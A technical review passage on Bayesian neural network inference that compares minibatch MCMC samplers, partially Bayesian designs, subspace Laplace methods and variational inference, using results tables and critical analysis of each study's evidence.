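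They proved that this works in the limit of small steps if the minibatch noise is equally strong in every direction. If it isn't, the chain no longer samples the posterior. Because the chain moves at constant speed, a push along its direction of travel has no effect, and only sideways pushes turn it. If nearly all the noise acts along one axis, a chain moving across that axis turns often, while one moving along it hardly turns, so the chain spends too much time travelling along the noisy axis.

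The remedy is preconditioning, which here means rescaling the weights to make the noise even. The algorithm keeps a running estimate of how much each weight's minibatch gradient varies and divides the gradient by it. One test used a ten-dimensional Gaussian with very unequal widths and measured the squared error in the average squared position, relative to its variance. Plain SMILE had an error of 0.003 with even noise and 0.245 with uneven noise. Preconditioning reduced the latter to 0.038, compared with 0.184 for SGLD. This removed most of the added bias, but the error was still far above the full-data version's 0.0001. Preconditioning also treats each weight separately and ignores how the noise changes from place to place in weight space.

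In a comparison on small regression networks, minibatches did not reduce the total arithmetic needed for a given quality. On the airfoil data, full-data MILE had a log-likelihood of 0.665. Preconditioned SMILE, which uses minibatches, reached 0.438 with the same number of steps and 0.633 with the same number of passes through the data, which takes many more steps. On the energy data, SMILE reached 2.018 with the same number of passes, against 2.204 for MILE. These results agree with the estimate from Welling and Teh's analysis that the total arithmetic doesn't depend on minibatch size. Minibatches do make sampling feasible when a single full-data gradient takes too long to compute or doesn't fit in memory.

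On a larger network, an image classifier with 428,000 weights, SMILE diverged at every step size tried, with or without preconditioning. The final version, pSMILE, tracks the usual size of the energy error. If a step's error is above the 98th percentile, the algorithm undoes the step and resets the momentum. It also shrinks the step size by 2% after large errors and raises it by 2% after very small ones. Undoing steps guards against divergence but, unlike Metropolis-Hastings rejection, doesn't make the samples exact.

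The two largest image tests used a ResNet-18 (11.2 million weights) on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer (22 million weights) on Imagenette, a set of about 13,000 photographs in ten classes. The last column for each test shows the area under the risk-coverage curve, which is lower when a model's uncertainty and accuracy make it better at selective prediction.

| Method | CIFAR-10 log-likelihood | Accuracy | Risk-coverage area | Imagenette log-likelihood | Accuracy | Risk-coverage area |
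|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | −0.303 | 90.0% | 0.0161 | −0.986 | 76.9% | 0.0645 |
| Cyclical SGLD | −0.258 | 91.4% | 0.0111 | −0.782 | 76.4% | 0.0691 |
| SGHMC | −0.291 | 91.0% | 0.0127 | −0.784 | 75.8% | 0.0758 |
| pSMILE | −0.260 | 91.4% | 0.0113 | −0.771 | 77.3% | 0.0589 |

On CIFAR-10, pSMILE did no better than cyclical SGLD, a much simpler sampler, but both clearly beat the ensemble. On Imagenette, the older samplers had a better log-likelihood than the ensemble but a worse risk-coverage area, so a user who refers doubtful images for review would have been better off with the ensemble. Only pSMILE beat the ensemble on both measures. It also needs less tuning than the older samplers, whose results depend heavily on the step size. The trial runs needed to find a good step size add to the computation those samplers require.

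### Making minibatch errors cancel

*Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics* (Paulin, Whalley and colleagues, 2024) describes SMS-UBU, a sampler that reduces the minibatch error by choosing the order of the batches. It splits the training set at random into batches, takes one step with each, and then goes through them again in reverse order.

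Using every batch equally often makes the minibatch gradients add up to the full gradient, but their order still matters because an early gradient affects the weights for longer than a late one. The reverse pass evens this out by using the first batch last. Each step still takes only one minibatch gradient.

The bias in averages is proportional to the step size h with randomly chosen minibatches, and to h²√d with SMS-UBU, where d is the number of weights. Cutting the step size to a tenth takes ten times as many steps, but with SMS-UBU it cuts the bias to a hundredth instead of a tenth. The proof assumes that U curves upwards everywhere, so there is only one mode. Neural networks break this assumption, and Paulin and colleagues use the method to sample around individual modes found by training.

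The largest test used a wide image classifier for CIFAR-10 with 73 million weights. According to figures Sommer and Rügamer collected, SMS-UBU had an NLL of 0.31 and a calibration error of 0.005, compared with 0.56 and 0.014 for stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights a network passes through late in training. That is a large improvement, on a network far larger than NUTS can handle. But without a deep ensemble for comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from sampling around the modes and how much from averaging several networks.

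### What parallel hardware cannot shorten

If chains run in parallel, more processors might seem to make sampling as fast as anyone likes. Liang, Lukens and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Monte Carlo*, measured the limit. They tested parallel HMC chains and sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), which moves a whole population of networks from the prior to the posterior in stages. Each stage has the target

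p(D | w)^λ p(w)

and λ rises from 0, which gives the prior, to 1, which gives the posterior. At every stage the algorithm weights each network by how well it fits the data, draws a new population in proportion to these weights, and moves each network with some MCMC steps so that copies drift apart.

SMC also offers a way to weight the modes. Each population yields an estimate of p(D), the normalising constant that MCMC avoids computing. Liang and colleagues run many separate populations and weight each in proportion to its estimate. They proved that the expected squared error then falls in inverse proportion to the number of populations, provided that the likelihood is bounded and the MCMC steps mix well. In a 16-dimensional test with two modes holding 20% and 80% of the probability, only SMC found the right answer. For large networks, the estimates could differ by many orders of magnitude,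 and one population would then determine the result.

Both methods have a minimum running time because each chain or population must take enough steps, one after another, for its samples to stop depending on the starting point. Liang and colleagues found that these steps take more than ten times as long as training one network, however many processors are available. The table shows the effect of stopping HMC early. The networks were trained on about 1,000 images of the digits 0 to 7, and the unfamiliar inputs included the digits 8 and 9 and noise. The last three columns give the epistemic uncertainty in nats.

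| Method | Epochs in sequence | Accuracy | NLL | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trained network | 160 | 92.3% | 0.253 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deep ensemble of 10 | 176 | 92.4% | 0.246 | 0.010 | 0.055 | 0.122 |
| HMC, stopped early | 160 | 78.4% | 1.273 | 0.303 | 0.325 | 0.598 |
| HMC, anchored | 160 | 93.0% | 0.233 | 0.056 | 0.265 | 0.459 |
| HMC, long run | at least 20,000 | 93.6% | 0.222 | 0.097 | 0.410 | 0.713 |

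Stopping early lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points compared with the long run. Liang and colleagues say that the uncertainty remains valuable in such runs, which is true for unfamiliar inputs. But the uncertainty was almost the same for correct and wrong answers, so a user couldn't use it to decide which digits to refer.

Anchoring replaces the prior with a Gaussian centred on an already trained network, with a tenth of the original variance. The chains then start close to a good solution and have less space to explore. In 160 epochs the anchored networks came close to the long run on every measure except the amount of epistemic uncertainty. However, the speedup comes from sampling a different posterior from the original, because anchoring uses the training data twice, once to centre the prior and once in the likelihood.

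Liang and colleagues started their unanchored chains from random draws and used full-data gradients throughout, so the barrier of ten training times doesn't refute the case for warm starts. Their result shows that parallel hardware alone is not enough and that the chains need some other information to get near the answer.

Minibatches can also speed up SMC. In *Investigating Batch Inference in a Sequential Monte Carlo Framework for Neural Networks*, Millard, Murphy and colleagues (2026) used batches of 500 images for the first 90% of the iterations and the full training set for the rest. On MNIST this took 1,536 seconds instead of 10,659, and accuracy fell from 98.0% to 97.8%. Using the small batches throughout took 453 seconds and gave 97.6% accuracy. The networks had fewer than 100,000 weights, and the tests measured accuracy and loss, both of which can be good even if the particles represent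 the posterior poorly.

### Does sampling now cost as much as training?

Sommer and Rügamer argue that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the training that found it, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times as long. The running times of MILE, which is part of their evidence, give this some support. Sampling took between 0.95 and 4 times as long as training the ensemble, and less than twice as long on four of the six datasets.

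But the comparison is with training an ensemble. If ten chains each take as long to sample as to train, the total compute is twice that of training ten ordinary networks and 20 times that of training one, so moving from a single network to a BNN is still a large step.

MILE also does far more arithmetic than ordinary training, even though the two take similar times. Each MILE chain makes 120,000 passes through the training data, compared with a few hundred in a typical training run. The times are probably similar because a processor can handle a small dataset all at once, while ordinary training splits it into many small updates that leave the hardware partly idle. That advantage should disappear as datasets grow. In Sommer, Nozadze and colleagues' tests, MILE's running time rose with the square of the number of training examples.

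For larger networks, Sommer and Rügamer present a table of four experiments. Two are the pSMILE results above, which come from their own group. The third is the network with 73 million weights, and the fourth is a fine-tuned language model that became better at detecting unfamiliar text but slightly worse at predicting English. The table compares the quality of predictions but not running time, so it is good evidence that sampling works with tens of millions of weights, but not that it can be done in the same time as training.

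An older experiment suggests that good samples can take more computation. In Izmailov and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, the cyclical SGHMC chains that came closest to HMC ran for 10,000 epochs each, 20 times as long as training a single network. The pSMILE results for ResNet-18 measure performance on test data, not closeness to a near-exact posterior. Running the new samplers on Izmailov and colleagues' network would show whether they match HMC as closely in less time.

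Nobody can guarantee that such chains converge, so Sommer and Rügamer argue instead that the chains give better predictions than other methods for the same computation. On the airfoil data, a single warm-started chain of 1,000 samples matched a deep ensemble of 35 networks and took less time to produce. But each prediction from the chain takes 1,000 forward passes, compared with 35 for the ensemble.

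### The cost of every prediction

Sommer and Rügamer think that once sampling is fast, the main practical bottleneck is prediction, which can take up to 1,000 times as much computation as it does with a single network.

If each prediction takes 1,000 forward passes, prediction will have used as much computation as training and sampling after roughly 900,000 images. A forward and backward pass together take about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, so training one network on 50,000 images for 300 epochs is equivalent to about 45 million forward passes. Training ten networks takes 450 million, and this estimate assumes that sampling takes as many again. A hospital might never classify 900,000 images, but a large online service could do so in minutes.

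The simplest remedy is thinning, which means keeping only some of the samples. Neighbouring samples are so similar that the first few bring most of the benefit. In Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues' airfoil test, ten samples raised the log-likelihood from the plain ensemble's 0.19 to 0.50, and 1,000 samples raised it to 0.58. Ten samples gave about 80% of the gain with 1% of the forward passes.

As an alternative to thinning, Sommer and Rügamer suggest compressing the stored samples for each task, which they call distillation. This could involve giving some networks more weight than others, or training a model that generates plausible weights on demand. It could also correct some of the sampler's faults, such as duplicates and badly weighted modes. They present this as a research programme and don't measure how much it would save. Distillation more often means training one network to imitate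 the averaged predictions. Prediction then needs only a single pass, but a network that has learned only the average can't show whether the original networks disagreed.

Another approach is to use fewer networks for easy inputs. In *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?*, Denoodt and Hess (2026) draw networks one at a time and track an interval for each class's average probability. They stop when the lower end of the leading class's interval is above the upper end of every other class's interval. Their intervals have a 95% probability of remaining correct throughout sampling. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals would be unsafe because checking them every few draws gives them many chances to be wrong.

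On CIFAR-100, the adaptive rule used an average of 48.6 networks per image and chose the same class as a reference average of 1,000 networks for 99.8% of images. Matching that agreement with a fixed number of networks required 136 per image and took 2.24 times as long. Half the images needed 24 networks or fewer, while about a tenth were still undecided after 200. A user who could accept 98.4% agreement would do better with a fixed 30 networks per image, which took half as long as the adaptive rule.

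Denoodt and Hess also give a rule for thresholds, which stops sampling once it is clear whether any class has a probability above a value such as 0.95. A referral system needs to make this decision, but they tested only the choice of class. Their networks were independent draws from a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, and the guarantee doesn't hold for correlated samples taken in order from a chain. Picking stored networks at random would restore the guarantee, but only for the average of the stored set, so it wouldn't cover any error in the set itself.

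Pruning can also reduce the computation in each pass. *SoU-RHS* (2026) describes a Bayesian method that removes unneeded parts of an image network. It measures the computation for a prediction as the number of samples times the computation in one pass, relative to the full network. If pruning reduced a pass to 5% of the original arithmetic, 20 samples would take as much arithmetic as one pass through the full network. In its experiments, a few samples gave most of the improvement over an ordinary network, and just one substantially improved the log-likelihood and calibration.

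When delay matters more than total computation, different processors can handle the samples in parallel. Özdemir, Heyen and colleagues (2026) did this during training, with up to 16 graphics processors, in *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning*. When the number of samples grew with the number of processors, the running time stayed almost constant. With a fixed total of 16 samples, splitting the data among the processors was faster per epoch than splitting the samples, because sampling parallelism makes every processor load the same images. However, splitting the data is limited by memory in weather models, where only one or two examples may fit on a processor, and large combined batches can make training worse. The experiments used variational inference and dropout, but the networks from an MCMC run are just as easy to distribute. A thousand processors, each running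 one network, could produce a prediction almost as quickly as a single network would, but with a thousand times the hardware and energy.

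## What is lost if only part of the network is Bayesian?

The samplers described so far treat every weight as uncertain. A partially Bayesian network keeps most weights at their trained values and has a posterior over only the rest. It needs less memory, because all its sampled networks share the fixed weights, and each sampling step can take less computation. But its uncertainty estimate leaves out any disagreement between networks that would come from changing the fixed weights.

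### Treating trained weights as known

Let w_S stand for the sampled weights and ŵ_F for the trained values of the fixed ones. A partially Bayesian network draws from

p(w_S | D, ŵ_F) ∝ p(D | w_S, ŵ_F) p(w_S)

Sampling some weights and fixing the rest at their trained values gives the posterior of a model in which the fixed values are known. This posterior usually has less uncertainty than the full posterior, and the most uncertainty is lost when the sampled and fixed weights can compensate for each other.

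Suppose a model computes ax₁ + bx₂, each weight has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and every training input has x₁ = x₂. If the data determine only that a + b = 2, many combinations of a and b remain possible. For the input (1, 0), the model's output is a, which has mean 1 and variance 0.5 under the full posterior. Training gives a = b = 1. If only a is treated as Bayesian and b stays fixed at 1, then a must also be 1, so the variance is zero no matter how many samples are drawn.

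This loss is not always harmful. As in the dead pixel example, prior spread in directions that the data don't constrain can ruin predictions on corrupted inputs. In *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?*, Sharma, Farquhar and colleagues (2022) ran HMC on growing subsets of a small network's weights, starting with those that had the largest trained values. As the subset grew, predictions improved at first, then levelled off on ordinary test data but got worse on test data from a range of inputs missing from training.

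In a one-dimensional example with about 50 data points, sampling only the first hidden layer took about a seventh of the time needed to sample the whole network, and gave similar uncertainty between clusters of data. A partly Bayesian network also did best when a large network was trained on CIFAR-10 with variational inference. Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 0.168 with only the last block and output layer Bayesian, 0.187 for the plain network and 0.214 with every weight Bayesian. The variational approximation is crude, so the fully Bayesian network's poor result may not reflect its true posterior.

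Sharma and colleagues argue that partial networks should be judged by their predictions, not by how well they approximate a full BNN, partly because nobody has a reliable full posterior to approximate. Under some corruptions, the three chains of the large HMC experiment on CIFAR-10 all predicted the same class for less than 60% of the images.

### Is the last layer enough?

For numerical predictions with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior of the Bayesian last layer described earlier has an exact formula, so it needs no MCMC. *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation grows like r³ + Nr², where r is the number of features from the fixed layers and N is the number of training examples.

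A linearised version of the whole network approximates the effect of small weight changes by multiplying each change by its gradient. The computation needed for exact inference in this version grows like N³ + N²p, where N is the number of training examples and p is the total number of weights. With 50,000 examples and 10 million weights, this expression is about two million times the corresponding one for a Bayesian last layer with 500 features.

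Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues argue that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the earlier layers. Their correction uses the last-layer features to predict the gradients of the earlier weights, and widens the last layer's prior accordingly. They prove that the corrected variance is never below the standard one. Any wider prior would have that effect, so the theorem doesn't show that the extra uncertainty appears on the right inputs. Their experiments provide evidence that it does, since calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs improved.

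By contrast, *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) found that using only the last layer matched full linearisation across regression, image and language tasks, with much less computation. Its theory, which covers wide networks with random weights, predicts an advantage for full linearisation only when training examples greatly outnumber the units in a layer, and in the experiments that advantage disappeared after training.

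The two results conflict less than they appear to, because a last layer can have too little variance under a given prior and still perform well once the prior's width is tuned. Both papers compare the last layer with a fuller alternative, a network linearised around one trained solution, so neither comparison accounts for disagreement between separate modes.

What is lost may also depend on the task. In *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025), a ResNet-18 with a Bayesian last layer detected unfamiliar images about as well as a fully Bayesian one when trained on CIFAR-10, but the fully Bayesian network did better on the harder CINIC-10 dataset. For numerical predictions, Sharma and colleagues point out that a Gaussian distribution over the last layer always produces a Gaussian prediction, which can't represent an answer that is probably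 near 10 or near 14 but not in between.

### Choosing weights throughout the network

Subnetwork inference allows the Bayesian weights to be anywhere in the network. Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, use four steps:

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
2. Select a small subset of its weights.
3. Fit a Gaussian posterior to that subset, including the correlations between weights.
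4. Predict with the whole network, using the posterior for the subset and trained values for the rest.

The third step uses the Laplace approximation, which centres a Gaussian on the trained weights and sets its width from the curvature of the loss. Because a full covariance matrix stores the correlations between every pair of weights, one for the 11.2 million weights of a ResNet-18 would take about 500 terabytes, while one for 42,438 of them (0.38%) takes about 7 gigabytes.

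Daxberger and colleagues choose the subset of weights that minimises the Wasserstein distance between the full and partial posteriors, a measure of how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the weights are treated as independent, the squared distance is the sum of the variances of the fixed weights, so the best subset is the weights with the largest posterior variances.

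A weight with a large variance doesn't necessarily have a large effect on predictions, however. The first attempt on ResNet-18 selected weights attached to ReLUs that output zero for every training image. These weights had no effect on the network's output for those images, so they kept their full prior variance. A different variance estimate, based on how much each weight moves during further training, avoided the problem.

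With the revised selection, the subnetwork had a higher log-likelihood than an ensemble of five networks at every level of corruption on CIFAR-10, although the ensemble was more accurate. A random subset of the same size did much worse. But Sharma and colleagues found that, on another CIFAR-10 network, a similar selection rule did worse than making the input and output layers Bayesian, so no selection rule is yet clearly best.

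The prior also needs adjusting, because the same prior produces less varied predictions when fewer weights are uncertain. Daxberger and colleagues suggest multiplying the prior's variance by the ratio of total weights to weights in the subset, which would be 263 for the ResNet-18 subnetwork. In practice they tuned the prior on held-out data, so the size of the uncertainty depended on this tuning as well as on the posterior.

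### An ordered prior and three partial designs

Daxberger and colleagues did not use MCMC, so their results don't show whether a smaller posterior is easier to sample. Carter and Sell (2025), in *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks*, measured uncertainty, computing time and mixing together. They used a prior that Sell and Singh (2020), in *Trace-class Gaussian priors for Bayesian learning of neural networks with MCMC*, had designed for wide networks. After the first layer, the weight from unit j in one layer to unit i in the next has the prior variance

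σ² / (ij)^α, with α > 1

With α = 2, the variance is σ² for the weight between the first units of two layers and σ²/625 for the weight between their fifth units. Weights from the inputs have variance σ²/i^α, the same for every input. "Trace-class" means that the variances have a finite sum even if the layers are infinitely wide.

The ordering helps a sampler because exchanging two hidden units now changes the prior probability, which removes some of the equivalent modes. It also suits a sampler whose acceptance rate does not fall to zero as the network widens. Carter and Sell used such a method, the preconditioned Crank-Nicolson Langevin algorithm. Without its gradient term, a step from u to v is

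v = [(2 − δ)u + √(8δ) ξ] / (2 + δ)

where ξ is a fresh draw from the prior and δ controls the step size. If u has the prior's variance, so does v, because (2 − δ)² + 8δ = (2 + δ)². Weights that the data hardly affect therefore add little to the rejection rate, however many there are.

Carter and Sell first train an ordinary network and then make it partly Bayesian in one of three ways:

- **Separate:** a small, fully Bayesian network runs beside the trained one, and the prediction is the sum of their outputs.
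- **Output:** some of the weights into the output layer become Bayesian, along with the output bias.
- **Mixed:** the most important units in every hidden layer become Bayesian, including their biases and the weights that connect them to one another.

In the output and mixed designs, a unit's importance is the sum of the squares of its bias and incoming weights after training. All three designs widen the prior so that its total variance matches that of the full BNN.

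### Speed and coverage on a sine curve

The main experiment used 100 noisy observations of a sine curve, with inputs between −5 and 5 and a noise variance of 1. Carter and Sell repeated it 100 times with new data. The network had two hidden layers of 50 tanh units each and 2,701 parameters in total. Each partial version had 13 or 46 Bayesian parameters. The chains ran for 500,000 steps after warm-up, on a laptop without a graphics processor. Carter and Sell calculated the effective sample size (ESS) from predictions, not weights.

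| Design | Bayesian parameters | Time (s) | ESS | ESS per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,701 | 689 | 2,591 | 3.8 |
| Separate | 13 | 413 | 9,788 | 23.7 |
| Separate | 46 | 418 | 6,104 | 14.6 |
| Output | 13 | 255 | 3,074 | 12.1 |
| Output | 46 | 255 | 3,405 | 13.4 |
| Mixed | 13 | 551 | 1,692 | 3.1 |
| Mixed | 46 | 553 | 2,245 | 4.1 |

The separate design with 13 parameters produced effective samples six times as fast as the full BNN, mostly because its chain mixed better. The output design was more than three times as fast, mostly because its steps took less time. The output design's gradient calculation can stop at the last layer, but the mixed design must carry gradients back through the whole network, so sampling only 13 of 2,701 parameters cut its running time by just 20%. Carter and Sell say that better code could reduce the running time further.

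The output design's ESS per second also varied widely across the repeats, with a standard deviation of about 13, as large as its mean. Since ESS can't be negative, some runs must have mixed far better than average and many others worse, so a user could not count on a threefold gain.

The faster designs lost more of the uncertainty. Carter and Sell measured how often intervals at the 65%, 95% and 99% levels contained the true sine curve. The mixed design had similar coverage to the full BNN but was barely faster on this problem. The separate and output designs had slightly worse coverage. Coverage improved in every design when the number of Bayesian parameters rose from 13 to 46.

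Test NLL gave a different ranking. The separate design with 13 parameters had the best average, 548 over 1,000 test points, compared with 572 for the full BNN. This is consistent with the coverage results because observation noise was much larger than the uncertainty about the curve, so a model could score well even if its intervals for the curve were too narrow.

A test on real data was more favourable to the output design. Carter and Sell predicted the number of rings in abalone shells, which indicates age, from eight measurements of each animal. They trained on 2,923 animals and tested on 1,254. The separate design was overconfident, but the larger versions of the output and mixed designs were almost indistinguishable from the full BNN. One small dataset is not enough to establish that this holds more widely, but if it does, the output design would save a useful amount of computation.

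### Why faster mixing is not faster sampling of the full posterior

Carter and Sell note that their designs target different posteriors. The effective sample size (ESS) measures how precisely a chain estimates averages over its own target, so it cannot show how far that target is from the full posterior.

Suppose the full posterior gives a prediction a standard deviation of 0.5, while a partial posterior gives it 0.3. With 50 effective samples, the full chain estimates its standard deviation to within about 10%, or 0.5 ± 0.05. With 5,000 effective samples, the partial chain estimates 0.3 to within 1%, but that is still about 0.2 below the full posterior's standard deviation. If only one weight were Bayesian, a chain could mix almost perfectly and still miss nearly all the disagreement among plausible networks.

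A fair comparison would measure how long each design takes to reach a given coverage or test log-likelihood. It would also include a deep ensemble and a modern sampler with warm starts, because a design that improves sixfold on a slow chain may still not beat the best alternative.

### What the CIFAR-10 times show

Carter and Sell also timed their designs on CIFAR-10. The ranges cover two sizes of each partial design, and the times are for 500 stored samples.

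| Design | Sampling time (s) | NLL |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network, not Bayesian | – | 1.30 |
| Full | 26,192 | 2.09 |
| Separate | 4,831–5,296 | 1.34 |
| Mixed | 24,922–25,584 | 1.77–1.96 |
| Output | 471–475 | 1.37–1.54 |

The output design was about 55 times as fast as the full BNN, which shows how much computation a sampler can save by not sampling the earlier layers. But the experiment doesn't test how much useful uncertainty remains, because the full BNN was only slightly better than guessing, and matching it would show little. A model that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have an NLL of 2.30. The separate and output designs had lower NLLs because they stayed close to the trained network, but even that network was weak compared with the plain network of Sharma and colleagues, which had an NLL of 0.187.

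Carter and Sell also multiplied the log-likelihood by 1,000 to balance it against a strong prior. If their loss is an average over the training images, as is usual, this gives 50,000 images the weight of 1,000, and the chain samples a much flatter distribution than the ordinary posterior. The reported standard deviations are across posterior samples, which suggests that each reported NLL is an average of the individual networks' scores. The NLL of the networks' averaged prediction could be much better. The paper gives no ESS for CIFAR-10, so we can't tell how many independent networks the 500 samples are worth.

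### Using directions instead of individual weights

In *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, Edeling and Coveney (2026) vary a trained network along a few directions in weight space instead of choosing which weights to treat as Bayesian. Each direction can change every weight at once. They choose the directions along which the average training loss curves most sharply, since small moves there change the predictions most.

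Their method finds the directions without storing the full curvature matrix. It needs only the product of that matrix with a series of vectors, and each product takes a forward and a backward pass through the data. Finding d directions takes about d + 10 products. The approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with variance along direction j of

1 / (βλ_j + 1/σ₀²)

where λ_j is the curvature, σ₀² the prior variance and β the weight given to the data. To predict, the method draws random moves along the chosen directions and runs the altered networks. There is no Markov chain, so mixing is not a concern.

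The posterior variance depends heavily on β. For N examples with noise variance s², the ordinary posterior has β = N/s². Edeling and Coveney prefer β = 1/s², which gives the whole dataset the weight of one average example. With 1,000 examples and λ_j, s² and σ₀² all equal to 1, the variance is 0.001 under the ordinary scaling and 0.5 under theirs.

They tested both versions by adding directions until the 90% intervals contained at least 90% of held-out observations. For a network of 2,701 weights trained on 50 points from a noisy curve, their scaling needed 2 directions and ordinary scaling needed 31. With 1,000 training points, their scaling still needed 2, while ordinary scaling needed 43 and its average predictions became visibly worse. On a concrete-strength dataset, with a network of about a million weights, their scaling needed 3 directions, while ordinary scaling covered only about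 60% of the observations even with 50 directions.

These results are weaker evidence against ordinary scaling than they appear. The intervals include the spread of the network's outputs and leave out the observation noise, but the test requires them to contain noisy observations. With plentiful data, even a correct posterior should fail this test, because the curve is known precisely while the observations still scatter around it.

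By a rough calculation, under ordinary scaling, each direction adds at most s²/N to the average variance of the predictions on the training inputs, where s² is the noise variance and N is the number of training examples. With 50 directions and 1,000 examples, the total is at most 0.05s². An interval of two standard deviations either side of the true curve would then contain about 35% of noisy observations. Edeling and Coveney measured about 40% in a linearised version of this experiment. Coverage is low here mostly because the interval leaves out observation noise, not because the model is overconfident about the curve.

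Their own scaling lets each direction contribute as much as s², so a few directions can imitate the noise. The resulting intervals may still be useful as error bars, but they hardly narrow as data accumulate, so they don't measure epistemic uncertainty in the usual sense. The test used the same observations to choose the number of directions and to report coverage, so there is no independent check.

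The third test used a molecule generator with about 1.6 million weights, which writes chemical structures one symbol at a time. The original network produced 8,692 valid molecules out of 10,000. Under Edeling and Coveney's scaling, that number fell to 6,863 with one direction, 5,279 with two and 4,435 with three. Ordinary scaling left it almost unchanged. The experiment measured how sensitive the generator is to changes in its weights. It did not test whether the uncertainty identified bad molecules. Highfield (2026), a co-author of Coveney's, adds in the plain-language account *How Science Works* that nobody has yet shown that the method detects hallucinations in a chatbot.

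The method also explores only the neighbourhood of one trained network, and its tests do not compare it with MCMC or a deep ensemble. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (Faller and Martin, 2026) tests more directly whether a few directions are enough. It derives the subspace that best reproduces the full Laplace approximation for a given dataset, and finds a close match where the full calculation is feasible. According to Edeling and Coveney, that approach needs tens to hundreds of directions, which is still a tiny fraction of the weight space.

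## Do methods without MCMC come close enough?

Most people who want uncertainty estimates from a neural network don't use MCMC. They fit a simple distribution to the posterior, keep some randomness in the network at prediction time, or train several networks and compare their predictions. These methods all take far less computation than near-exact sampling, but each leaves out different parts of the posterior.

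### Variational inference

Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The user picks a family of simple distributions q(w) and searches it for the one closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of ln q(w) − ln p(w | D) over weights drawn from q. Nobody can compute it directly for a large network, because it contains p(D), but there is a way around this:

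E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ prior) = ln p(D) − KL(q ‖ posterior)

The first term on the left is high when networks drawn from q fit the data, and the second is a penalty for moving away from the prior. Since p(D) doesn't depend on q, maximising the left side minimises the divergence from the posterior.

The most common family, mean-field, gives each weight its own independent bell curve. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, point out that this doubles the number of parameters and slows convergence. In the CIFAR-10 comparison with HMC, variational inference trained for 1.6 times as many epochs as an ordinary network. After training, each prediction takes S forward passes, one for each network drawn from q.

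The divergence is an average over q, so it becomes large if q puts probability where the posterior has almost none. Plausible regions that q misses add much less to it, so the best q is usually too narrow. *Beyond prediction* (2015) gives the exact result for a Gaussian posterior with covariance matrix Σ. The best independent bell curve for weight k has variance

1 / (Σ⁻¹)_kk

This is never larger than the true variance, and equals it only if weight k is uncorrelated with all the others.

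Suppose a model computes ax₁ + bx₂, and the weights a and b each have a posterior variance of 1 and a correlation of −0.9. Standard mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, gives each a variance of only 0.19, the variance it would have if the other weight were known. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) proves that an independent approximation to a correlated posterior can get at most one of three things right: the variances of the weights, their precisions (here, one over the variance with the other weights known) or the overall volume of the distribution. In this example, the standard method gets the precisions right.

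Underestimating the variances of the weights doesn't always make predictions overconfident. For the input (1, 1), the output is a + b, with a true variance of 0.2 and a mean-field variance of 0.38. For (1, −1), the true variance is 3.8 and the mean-field variance is still 0.38. *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves that this pattern is general in linear regression when the prior is equally wide in every direction. Averaged over the training inputs, the mean-field variance of the predictions is at least as large as the true variance. The mean-field variance is too small in directions where the training inputs vary little, and a warning is most useful in those directions.

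The mean-field approximation's excess variance grows with the number of weights. Suppose the data reduce the variance to 0.01 in one direction that involves all the weights equally, and leave it at the prior's value of 1 in every other direction. Along the informed direction, the mean-field variance is 0.02 with two weights but 0.91 with 1,024, which is close to the prior's value.

Odgers and colleagues have only preliminary evidence for neural networks. When they widened a two-layer network from 16 to 512 units per layer, its intervals became much wider on the same data. *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* (2021) proves a related result for networks with one hidden layer, whose average prediction converges to zero as the width grows, whatever the data. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) found that mean-field networks can also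 badly underestimate uncertainty in the gaps between clusters of data, where it should rise.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation, mentioned earlier for subnetworks, centres a Gaussian on the trained weights ŵ:

p(w | D) ≈ Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance (H + I/σ₀²)⁻¹

H is the curvature of the negative log-likelihood at ŵ, and σ₀² is the prior variance. In the earlier one-weight MCMC example, the total curvature is 3, so the approximation gives a variance of 1/3. This is exact because the posterior is Gaussian.

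The method adds little computation to training, since it needs only a few extra passes through the data and works on networks that are already trained. A full covariance matrix is too large for most networks, so users keep only its diagonal, blocks of it, or the part for the last layer. Each prediction takes S forward passes, or one calculation with gradients if the user treats the network as linear near ŵ.

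The curvature at a peak describes only the area close to it. If the data fix the product of the weights at 1 in the earlier network, w₂ × ReLU(w₁x), a small move from (1, 1) towards (2, 0) leaves the product almost unchanged, so the Gaussian is wide in that direction. But a draw at (1.8, 0.2) has a product of 0.36 and fits the data badly. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the Technical University of Denmark, attributes the well-known underfitting of sampled Laplace networks to this mismatch between a straight Gaussian and the curved sets of weights that give the same predictions. The linear version avoids the problem because it treats these sets as straight. The *'In-Between' Uncertainty* study found that this version handled gaps between clusters of data much better than mean-field inference, at least in small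 networks.

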